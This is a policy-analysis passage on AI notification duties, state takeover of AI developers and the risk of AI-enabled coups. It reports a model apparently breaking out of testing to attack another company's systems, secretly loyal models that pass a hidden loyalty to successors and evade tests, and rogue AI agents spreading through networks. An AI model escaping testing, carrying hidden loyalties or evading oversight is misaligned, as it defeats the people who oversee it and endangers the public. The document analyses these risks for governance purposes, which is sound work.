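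Even unannounced models leave traces outside the company. Developers often train and run their models on other companies' computers, so a cloud provider may see a large training run before the public hears about it. The Cairo Review described cloud providers as possible "quasi-regulators" after reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5. It predicted that decisions about future releases would involve developers, cloud companies and the government. Employees also talk to people outside the company, and some have moved between AI companies and security agencies.

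Officials may also discover an unreleased model through its own actions. According to Leicht, OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of testing without instruction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is an especially bad time for officials to discover a model, because they learn what it can do from the damage it causes.

Intelligence services are the least visible source. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that a rival state could spy on projects at most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. American agencies face legal limits on spying on Americans, so Beijing might learn of an unreleased American model before Washington does. Washington could then find out by watching what Chinese spies were after, and that discovery would combine surprise with fear of a rival, which would probably make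 *l* high.

The best argument for a lower *d* comes from an older paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). Wasil, Smith and colleagues imagined a company whose new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. A few worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. Security officials have heard that AI research could accelerate out of control, but consider other threats more urgent. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline and government auditors working inside the companies.

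The federal government has since obtained early access to many models, and California protects employees who report certain dangers, so *d* is probably higher than it was in 2024. But much of that increase comes from companies cooperating. A company determined to avoid a legal notice would presumably also decline to volunteer its model for testing. For that company, *d* depends only on sources it can't control, such as spies, cloud providers and disaffected staff, and may be well below the industry-wide figure.

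How soon outsiders discover a capability also depends on what it does. A model that breaks into computers leaves victims or leads to software patches, which people notice. A model that makes a company's own researchers more productive could go unnoticed for much longer, because from outside its effects would look like ordinary commercial success. It could also be more valuable if it helped the company build its later products.

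### Exercises and forecasts

Researchers have tried to learn how officials would behave by putting people in their position. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, runs a series of "Day After" exercises about AGI. In about a year it held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, and players spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 players spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds in two turns. In many sessions they play the president's senior security advisers, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course of action to the president.

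One of these scenarios begins with something very like a notice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it as a game six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then told the government that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for support.

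Players often wanted to help the labs, and proposed investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

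This supports part of the third premise, because news of a powerful model made many players want more of it. But the company had asked for help, so the players had little reason to consider taking over the company. The game also complicates the distinction between early notice and late discovery. The company told the players itself, but they still felt pressed for time because it did so only after reaching its goal. Notice this late could cause as much haste as a leak.

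The Robot Insurgency game, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, is closer to late discovery. It opens with a massive cyberattack that nobody can trace. About a week later in game time, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computer systems. Players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and a response suited to China made no sense against a rogue AI. They wanted ways to find compromised systems and shut them down, and thought they might need partnerships with AI companies because the experts worked there. So surprise mostly led players to want restraint and private help. But with the agents already loose, seizing a company would have achieved little, and the game doesn't show what players would have done about a secret model that was still in one place.

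RAND has run another scenario, about an AI-designed virus, more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials. Girven describes the purpose of the whole series as "not prediction but preparedness". These discussions do not provide a value for *n* or *l*.

Katzke and Futerman cited a different war game, about a race to transformative AI, in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This supports their warning about war, though players may be more willing to attack than real leaders because they don't face real retaliation.

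The most detailed forecast comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a three-hour workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants considered how likely the government is to lead the project that builds the first AI system able to make AI research on algorithms ten times faster, assuming an American developer builds it by the end of 2035. Leading the project meant both deciding when to start and stop development and acquiring the finished model.

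The average answer was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts. Participants also divided the total among five ways it could happen:

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Several labs in a consortium | 14% |
| A willing private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

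Nationalization and compulsion together come to 7%, about a fifth of the total. The participants evidently thought a government wanting such a system would probably recruit companies rather than force them. They put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project at 46%.

The 34% isn't an estimate of *n* or *l*, since the question did not specify how officials learned about the project. It also left out cases where a government acquires a model after a company has finished it, which the takeover argument is mostly about. Three participants thought such an acquisition more likely than a project the government led from the start. Two made a similar point about nationalization, which they expected to follow impressive results rather than interrupt a training run whose importance officials might not recognize. If they are right, early notice of a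 half-trained model carries less risk than later notice of a finished one.

One participant suggested that a sudden disaster could lead the government to nationalize a company. Another replied that officials would probably know enough about progress inside American companies to avoid being surprised. In the terms used above, the first was worried about *l*, which the second thought early knowledge would make irrelevant.

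These forecasts deserve caution. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion changed few minds. The organizers showed participants data on 35 earlier American technologies. A simple model that gave each group of cases equal weight put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, but past AI systems alone would have suggested 23%. According to the workshop's report, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was then only 13% for a government project developing "transformative AI", though that question used a different definition. Some of the participants' reasons now look weaker. Three thought the political climate ruled out nationalization, but since then a senator has proposed half-ownership of the large AI companies and the president has considered taking stakes in them.

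A better test of the takeover argument would present the same model to two sets of players with the same legal powers. One set would hear about the model from the developer months before release, and the other would discover it after an incident. Even 52 games, as many as RAND's whole series included in its first year, might be too few to show a difference. If a takeover followed 10% of early notices and 20% of late discoveries, and each set played 26 games, the organizers should expect about three takeovers in the first set and five in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

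## Whether state control concentrates power more than private control

Even if notification makes a state takeover more likely, that is a reason to avoid notification only if state control is at least as dangerous as private control, which is the fourth premise. The danger is that power becomes concentrated in a small group that courts, voters, rivals or staff can no longer check. Company executives or government officials could form such a group. They face different checks, and AI would weaken some of these checks more than others.

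### What can stop a company, and what can stop a government

An AI company depends on people it doesn't control. Rivals can sell a better model, hire its researchers and publicize its faults. Customers can leave, regulators can fine it, courts can order it to stop, and its staff can resign or take evidence to the press. The state also has a monopoly of force, so if a chief executive ignores a court order, it can send police to enforce the order, and the company has no force of its own to resist them.

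Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Customers cannot switch if no other company has a comparable model. Antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows a monopoly won without anticompetitive behavior, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out. That report, which describes how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country, is the most detailed account of the risks of both state and private control.

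A government has no rival inside its borders, and the police work for it. But voters can remove its leaders, the legislature can refuse them money, and courts can rule against them. In the United States, the states also run their own courts, police and elections, so a president can't simply appoint the people who count the votes. Private companies can also check a government by refusing to supply what it wants. But the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms, so one company's refusal may not deprive the government of much.

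Nearly all the checks on a government depend on people who can refuse orders. Judges command no soldiers, so a ruling against a president takes effect because officials obey it. In October 1973, when President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, the attorney general and the deputy attorney general left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn Congress and the public against Nixon.

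Soldiers matter even more. A coup can succeed with very few of them, provided the others stay in their barracks. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 soldiers, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup has to sound out many people, any of whom might report the plot.

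AI could remove this last check by replacing the people who fly drones or select taxpayers for audit, who might otherwise resign, leak documents or worry about standing trial if the leader falls. Governments also hardly use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap, unlimited AI labor, a leader could investigate every minor offense by every opponent. If most public revenue came from taxing AI companies, leaders would also depend less on the prosperity of ordinary citizens, as has happened in some countries that rely on oil revenue.

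| Check | Whom it restrains | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and customers | A company | One developer gets too far ahead for others to compete |
| Regulators and courts | Both | Events move faster than a lawsuit, or outsiders can't understand the system |
| Staff | A company | AI does their work |
| The state's monopoly of force | A company | The company controls the military's AI or builds its own force |
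| Elections | A government | Leaders use AI for propaganda and surveillance |
| Legislature and federal structure | A government | AI revenue and cheap AI labor make the executive less dependent on others |
| Officials and soldiers | A government | AI replaces them |

Automation also removes a company's staff as a check on its executives, but an army outside the company could still stop them. A head of government who no longer needs human soldiers may be able to stage a coup that nobody can physically stop.

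In principle, designers could build the refusals into the AI. A drone that reliably rejected unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law but describe how hard this would be in a crisis. The president and the courts may disagree about what is lawful, and the system may know only what its commander has told it. A leader could use a more powerful AI adviser to search for the legal argument most likely to persuade the military systems. Armed forces may also not want weapons that second-guess their commanders.

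### Three mechanisms, and which of them need a state

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. When they wrote, in early 2025, models fell far short of this. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers by 2030. They base this range on an estimate that the company could perform about 10^23 operations a second by then, and on their own estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17.

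The simplest mechanism is open loyalty to one leader, which the report calls "singular loyalty". A company might train AI engineers to obey its chief executive, or a military might buy robots that put the president's orders above the law. This could happen without a plot, because a president lawfully commands the armed forces and has an ordinary reason to want obedient weapons. A country that feared a war might also not take the time to ask what the weapons would do if given an illegal order.

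A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think AI executives are the people most likely to create one. An executive could tell obedient AI researchers to put a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until one of them was in control of weapons. Tests might not reveal it. In an experiment the report cites, a team that could only question a model missed its hidden objective, though teams that could inspect the training data found it.

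The third mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. They may be able to hide how good it is. The report cites a forthcoming estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone will produce as much AI progress as three years at recent rates. If so, a competitor only four months behind would be like someone using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, against ChatGPT, which appeared about three years later.

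| Mechanism | What a company could do alone | What it would still need from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Replace its own staff with obedient AI | Command of AI soldiers or officials |
| Secret loyalty | Build it into its models and their successors | Use of those models by the military or government |
| Exclusive access, used for hacking | Find flaws that nobody else knows about | AI-run weapons already in service, which it could hijack |
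| Exclusive access, used to build a force | Design and manufacture drones or robots | Nothing, if officials fail to notice or stop it in time |

Open loyalty is therefore mainly a danger from governments, because controlling a company's own AI workers doesn't by itself give anyone control of a country. Secret loyalty suits a company best, but it requires the state to be a customer. Only the last route lets a company act entirely alone. In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories, and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the company's robots build swarms of small drones to attack political and military leaders. Davidson and colleagues consider it more plausible that a company would expand commercially and later turn military than that it would build a secret army from the start.

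A president can use open loyalty and exclusive access in far fewer steps. In another scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under one agency on national security grounds and keeps the best models for personal use. The models help the leader's party win elections. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. This scenario doesn't involve a robot army, because the leader already has a lawful claim to command the country's armed forces.

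Nationalization doesn't guarantee that elected leaders would be in control. The report also describes a scenario in which the director of a government project replaces the human researchers with AI and makes every new system secretly loyal to the director. Nobody outside the project understands the technology well enough to detect this, and the director uses the military's robots to overthrow the president. This could happen in a private company too, but a state project would already have the armed forces as its customer.

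The report doesn't estimate how many executives or officials would want to do any of this. It argues that the opportunity would be new and the damage enormous. That is enough reason to take both dangers seriously, though it doesn't show which is more likely.

### One project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared the current arrangement with a centralized one, in which the developers merge or all but one shut down. It tentatively concluded that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the note, also helped write the coup report, so the note isn't independent support for that report's view.

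The number of projects is a separate question from who owns them. A state could own one of four developers, and a private company could beat its rivals and become the only project. In practice the questions overlap, because centralizing development would require extensive government involvement.

#### Racing

A single Western project would have no Western competitors to race against. Forethought expected this to help less than it first appears, because regulation could also slow several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety by giving companies a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Forethought found the effect on the race with China harder to predict. Combining everyone's chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful near the end. But China might centralize in response, a large bureaucracy might move slowly, and pausing would be politically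 difficult if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

In the comments on a forum version of the note *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. More developers would mean more draws, even if none of them were racing. The critic thought one uncontrollable system would do more harm than a well-behaved one could undo, because destroying is easier than defending. On this view, the right policy is to draw rarely and inspect each ball carefully, which is easier if one authority decides.

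Someone who was apparently one of the note's authors replied that a single responsible developer could help everyone by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it. They argued that five projects, two of which had solved the problem, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors, and had seen no sign in the previous year of a race to be the safest. The critic's point about incentives is stronger, because sharing would cost a company money whatever its stated mission. The apparent author later replied that they had become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

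#### Security of the model weights

A thief who wants model weights needs to break into only one developer. The critic expected some companies to care less about security than others, which would make them easier to rob. If each of four companies had an independent 10% chance of losing its weights, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one of them did. Having several projects is usually defended on the grounds that they can check each other. That requires their models to be about equally good, which makes theft worse, because the least secure company's weights would then be about as dangerous as any other's.

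Forethought agreed that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, so China might try harder and start earlier. The government could instead require several companies to adopt strict security, or provide that security itself. Forethought cautioned that its note was not written by security experts and that this approach might be too difficult. If several companies can't be protected well enough, the case for one project becomes much stronger.

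#### Independent checks

A clearer advantage of having several projects is that they can check each other. Rival developers have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to expose it. They also sell their models, so the rest of society gets access to models close to the best. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers to a rival. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

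Designers could try to recreate these checks inside a single project. Forethought suggested limiting the central project to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. Many private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. But the central project would share its models only because of a rule that its leaders could change, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful.

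They also thought the difference between good and bad versions of state or private control was larger than the difference between the two. That is probably right, and it limits the fourth premise, because a badly regulated private race could be worse than a carefully supervised public project.

### An illustration with four developers

More developers means more people who might try to seize power, but also more who could stop them. Suppose there are four developers, and each independently has a 5% chance of attempting a power grab. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If rivals stop 80% of attempts, the risk of an unchecked power grab falls to about 3.7%. A single project with the same 5% chance of an attempt and nobody to stop it has a risk of 5%. These percentages are invented, and the comparison depends on how many developers there are, how likely each is to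 attempt a power grab, and how often rivals would stop one.

The break-even point is about 73%. If rivals stop a larger share of attempts than this, four developers are safer than one, and if they stop a smaller share, one is safer. (This treats two attempts as a single event. If rivals have to stop each attempt separately, the risk with four developers is about 3.9% and the break-even point is about 75%.)

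| Developers | Chance of at least one attempt | Share rivals must stop to match one unchecked project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None, since there are no rivals |
| 2 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 73% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 81% |

These figures fit the view that two projects could be better than either one or six. With two, the rival has to stop only about half of the attempts, but if it falls behind, no other project is left to stop them.

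Courts, staff and soldiers could restrain the leaders of a single project. If they would stop half of the leaders' attempts to seize power, the project's risk falls to 2.5%. With four developers, rivals would have to stop about 87% of attempts to bring the risk that low. The state can also restrain companies, as can their rivals. So the result depends heavily on how well a government can still police its own leaders, and AI soldiers and officials would weaken that ability.

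The sum also assumes that failures are independent. All four companies might use the same AI model to write their code or guard their systems, and a hidden loyalty in that model could compromise them all. A crisis that tempts one leader to seize power may also tempt the others. In the extreme case, all four attempt a power grab in the same circumstances, which have a 5% chance of arising. No rival is then left to defend the public, and the risk is 5%, the same as with a single project.

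Motives also differ, so we have no reason to expect the same 5% everywhere. A founder may want to protect a company from regulators, a president may want to stay in office, and an officer may believe that the government is losing a war. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would consider a coup only if they were in a position to succeed. If so, leading the only project would make an attempt more likely, and strong rivals would deter attempts as well as defeat them. But a legislature could vet the head of a public project, while the public has no say in who runs a private one.

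The sum also counts unsuccessful attempts as harmless, though they could kill people. Another omission came up in an online discussion of the coup report, *AI-enabled coups*. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and can't easily have other people supervise it, so an attempted human coup could make it much easier for an uncontrolled AI to take over. If that is right, each attempt is more dangerous than the illustration suggests, and this weighs most against having many developers who might try.

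### The case for state control and the case against it

Supporters of state control can extend the legitimacy argument behind notification duties by arguing that if a technology will decide wars and do most of the economy's work, someone chosen by the public should decide how to use it, not just know about it. In a public project, legislators can approve the leaders, inspect the work and cut off the money, and voters can remove the government that runs it. These checks often work badly, but a private company lacks most of them.

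A company might also come to rule without a coup. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how likely it is, that a company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than the rest of the country until it owned nearly everything. This could all be legal, so the police might never have a reason to intervene. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expected a few giant companies to absorb much of social and economic life, after which governments might take them over or they might in effect take over governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first developer could become a de facto world government if AI progress sped up enough. For someone who expects such outcomes, leaving AI in private hands also means accepting concentrated power, held by companies whose leaders the public does not elect.

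Barnett and Scher thought centralization might be crucial for governments to keep control of society and their monopoly on force. A single public project could also stop, whereas companies fear that a competitor will carry on if they pause. One authority could set one danger threshold for everyone in the country. Security is also a partial reason to centralize. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep model weights from determined foreign states without government help. However, a government can guard a company's data center without owning the company.

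The case against state control begins with the state's existing powers to tax, arrest, imprison and kill. In a free country, the state needs people willing to use these powers on its behalf. If AI did this work instead, the same leaders would control the law, the army and the means to run both without anyone's consent. A company that wanted to rule would have to defeat, deceive or slowly outgrow the state, while a president would only have to stop obeying its rules. This is the most convincing form of David Sacks's warning about a central government AI, because it doesn't depend on the politics of whoever is in office when the project starts.

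Secrecy weakens the argument from accountability. A government would probably classify an AGI project, so voters would know little about it, and the few legislators with clearances might not be able to judge what they were shown. A mistaken nationalization might also be permanent. A later government can sell a nationalized railway, but if an AGI system had made elections meaningless, voters might never be able to elect a government that would dismantle it.

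Some critics of centralization accept that it would have benefits. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on its dangers, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Barnett and Scher, who would rather halt frontier development than choose between the two, rated the risks of each:

| Risk | US national project | Private developers with light regulation |
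|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Mid |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in | High | Mid |

These are judgments rather than measurements. On power concentration they support the fourth premise, but a reader who worried most about terrorists would prefer the national project. Whether "at least as dangerous" is true therefore depends on which dangers are being compared.

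The critics have the better argument about concentration while several developers are similarly capable and the state can still enforce its laws against them. Private control then divides power more than a single state project would. It loses much of this advantage if one company gets far ahead, because its rivals can no longer restrain it. The government may then be the only check left, and a takeover would remove that check by making the company part of the government. The claim that state control concentrates power is also much weaker for lesser forms of control. A government that holds a few non-voting shares, or buys models from several competing companies, has far less power than one that commands the only project.

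### Safeguards for a government-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. Instead the paper proposed seven safety features for such a project, based partly on interviews with experts:

- **Reporting to the project's leaders.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever it showed a listed capability. They would also have an emergency channel, an anonymous way to dissent and protection from retaliation.
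- **Power to pause.** Any technical employee could halt a training run, with more senior approval needed to extend the pause. The president could order a halt too.
- **A binding board.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid the training or internal use of a model.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety work. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
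- **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A body separate from the developers would track foreign progress, so that nobody could exaggerate it to justify going faster, and would prepare for events such as stolen weights or a threat of war.
- **Verification research.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work.

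The board would have the most power. The project could not start training a model, use it internally or give it new permissions until the technical teams had presented evidence that this was safe and a supermajority of the board had agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse would base appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and include no more than three from one party. The safety board can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, whereas the AGI board could withhold approval.

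These are sensible protections against accidents, but they protect less against a coup. The paper says that concentration of power is beyond its scope, though it deserves serious attention. The board would judge technical safety and stay out of strategic decisions, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. But a model that does exactly what the president wants could pass every technical test and still be an excellent tool for staying in office. The board would have to ask whom the model obeys as well as whether anyone can control it.

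The paper does call for a plan in case people inside the project attempt a coup. The plan might involve emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but the military could intervene only if it didn't depend on the project's own AI.

To reduce this danger, Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless other risks made it necessary, and would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization. Several organizations would sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee it, and no official could make the most important decisions alone. The armed forces would buy AI from several independent developers, and no single person could command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted to avoid a narrow project and proposed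 a whole-of-society effort like the Apollo program.

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove such safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues answer that removing some of them requires another party's agreement, as with the terms of service in a contract between a developer and the government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this protection is weaker than they hoped. Such terms would protect the public better if every serious supplier insisted on them, or if Congress put them into law. Even a safeguard that a leader can remove has some value, because removing it takes time and may alert people.

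### Notice, access and command

A written notice can help officials ask for access or prepare an order, but on its own it gives them little power, because they can't use a model they have only read about.

None of the three mechanisms in the coup report works through notice alone. Making AI loyal to a leader requires control over how engineers train it or whose orders it follows in use. Hiding a loyalty requires tampering with the model or the process that produces it. Exclusive access requires using the model while others cannot. The June 2026 executive order allows 30 days of early use, which could give the government a temporary form of exclusive access if the developer agrees.

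Davidson and colleagues, who take the danger of a state coup seriously, want developers to disclose more, including what their models can do, how the models are supposed to behave, who uses them and how much computing power those users use. Rivals, legislators and auditors can't stop a power grab they know nothing about, whether it starts in a company or in a president's office. When their report came out in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California's risk summaries now cover internal use, but they are confidential.

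Notification can still shift power toward a president if only the executive branch receives it, because officials would have time to plan while Congress and the courts knew nothing. Davidson and colleagues want the information to go to executive officials, legislators from all the major parties, expert bodies and many of the developer's own staff. If all these groups were informed, a president who demanded the weights or ordered a change to the model's training would be more likely to face questions while the company still controlled both.

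## How a notification duty can limit what the state gains

Sending notices to legislators and auditors as well as to the executive would make a quiet takeover harder. A legislature can also make the notices less useful for a takeover by choosing what they contain, who receives them, what officials may do with them, when they are due, and whether they let anyone stop a release. Each of these limits reduces safety somewhat, and a determined government could get around most of them.

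*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) sets out the most detailed design. It adapts a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers hear of it. The design covers dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could do serious harm but may also help with defense. Whoever finds one, usually the developer, reports it to a clearinghouse, whose staff pass serious reports to "defenders" who can prepare for the danger, such as CISA for hacking or the health department for pathogens. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. The paper estimates that there would be 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies, and that a staff of 15 could handle them for about $8 million.

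### What the notice contains

A company could send the government a statement of risk, test results, a working login or the model weights. Under the 2024 proposal, it would send test results, its precautions and details of the computing it used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues even suggested that agencies announce that they don't want to know how a company achieved a capability. They were worried about leaks, but withholding these details would also make it harder for a government to copy the model. However, officials who don't know the method can't judge how soon other developers will discover it.

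The proposed report would include the location and owner of the computers that trained the model. Officials need this information to check security against foreign spies, but it may also reveal where the weights are, so including it looks like a mistake if the worry is a takeover. A company could supply it later, once officials had explained why they needed it.

Officials can use the Defense Production Act to demand information that a notice leaves out. Notices that contain little information therefore protect better against officials who would use whatever they were sent than against a president who has already decided to take the model.

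### The same notice, thin and full

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks by itself. A thin notice might read:

> An unreleased model passed our hacking threshold on March 3. In a closed test it broke into seven of ten simulated company networks without human help, usually through remote-access software. Our previous model broke into one. Only 40 employees can use the new model, and we will not release it before June. We think other developers could match it within nine months.

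The full version might add:

> The model found 14 flaws in the products listed below, and their makers have not fixed them yet. We attach working attack code, our instructions to the model and complete logs. Officials can use the model through the enclosed account, which has no safeguards. We keep the weights at the data center named in the annex.

| What an agency might want to do | With the thin notice | With the full notice |
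|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals and utilities | Yes, about remote-access software in general | Yes, about particular products |
| Check the developer's claim | Only by asking for more | Yes |
| Get the flaws fixed | No | Yes |
| Break into a foreign network | No | Yes, possibly the same day |
| Look for new flaws | No | Yes, until the company closes the account |
| Prepare an order for the model | Yes | Yes, with stronger evidence and an address |

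The full notice is more dangerous than it needs to be because it gives one agency both the flaws, which the software makers need, and the account, which the testers need. If the developer reported the flaws directly to the makers, the makers could fix them sooner, and the agency would need to know only which products to warn people about. This wouldn't work if a maker had gone out of business or didn't respond, so CISA would sometimes need the details. Even the thin notice would give an official enough information to start drafting an order.

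A limited notice may also lead to the state gaining access to the model. In a hacking scenario that O'Brien and colleagues wrote to illustrate their plan, a developer reports a capability partway through training. CISA confirms it and alerts the National Security Council, and federal agencies then use the model with the developer to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds an equivalent model and achieves little with it. This outcome is good and plausible. But the agencies are now using the model rather than just reading about it, and the flaws they find can also be used to break into foreign networks that run the same software. The scenario includes no safeguard to keep the list of flaws from the NSA.

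### Who receives it

O'Brien and colleagues considered placing the clearinghouse in CISA, the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or an Energy Department office. They thought companies might be more willing to report to the institute because it isn't a regulator. CISA would lead the group on hacking, and the NSA isn't listed as a member. But a Pentagon agency would join the groups on chemical and biological weapons, and reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. A civilian clearinghouse would therefore keep routine reports away from the people most able to order a takeover, but they would still receive the alarming reports that might tempt them to order one.

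The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives intelligence officials a role from the start. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system, argued against this, saying that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

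A civilian recipient would have less expertise than the NSA, which can judge a hacking model better than almost anyone. A civilian agency may also pass reports on, as China's industry ministry does. A statute could require it to record every transfer and send a copy to a congressional committee. A president could still order the agency to share a report, but the committee would know.

O'Brien and colleagues also considered a private clearinghouse, similar to one that Carnegie Mellon University runs for software flaws. A president couldn't order a private clearinghouse to hand over its files, though a subpoena might work. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government body, partly because the reports would need very strong security.

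### What officials may do with it

A law can limit how agencies use what companies tell them. When companies reported signs of a cyberattack, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let agencies use that information only for listed purposes, mainly defending computers and preventing serious harm. A similar law for AI could forbid agencies to use a notice for hacking operations, for procurement or to support a compulsory order.

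This ban would address the takeover argument more directly than any other change, but it could seriously hinder officials in an emergency. If a model had helped criminals shut down hospitals, officials might need to compel its developer to help, and the developer's notice might be their best evidence. An exception for emergencies would solve that problem but weaken the ban, because a president who wanted the model would probably call the situation an emergency.

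O'Brien and colleagues proposed a milder version for voluntary reports. Agencies would sign agreements to use the information only as specified, "to the extent this is legally feasible". That qualification could be a large loophole if another law let the president demand the model. An agency that broke its agreement would have to notify the clearinghouse immediately, and an investigation would follow.

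A breach would be hard to prove in any case, because an agency that exploited a reported flaw could claim to have found it independently, and the company could not check. Congress can also remove a restriction when it matters most. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A statutory promise could still help a company afterward, because under the Supreme Court's decision on Monsanto's trade secrets, the government may owe compensation for using data it had promised to keep confidential.

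The June order is much vaguer. It makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but it doesn't define an appropriate use or rule out intelligence work. It also leaves every agency's existing powers intact and gives companies no right to sue over a violation. A developer would need a separate agreement to get any real protection. Legal advice on Mondaq urged developers to check who would receive their material and whether the terms protected the weights.

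The details went into a framework that the administration finished in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. People briefed on the framework told Axios it called for high-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access during the review. Nolan thought the limits might apply to the developer's own employees. If so, the government could have fuller use of a company's best model for a month than most of the people who built it. If the limits apply to government employees instead, they are a sensible protection against misuse. Outsiders can't tell which employees are meant. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

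Officials have a reason to keep test questions secret, but they have no reason to hide a list of forbidden uses. Publishing the list would not help an attacker, and it would let legislators and employees recognize a violation.

### When it is due

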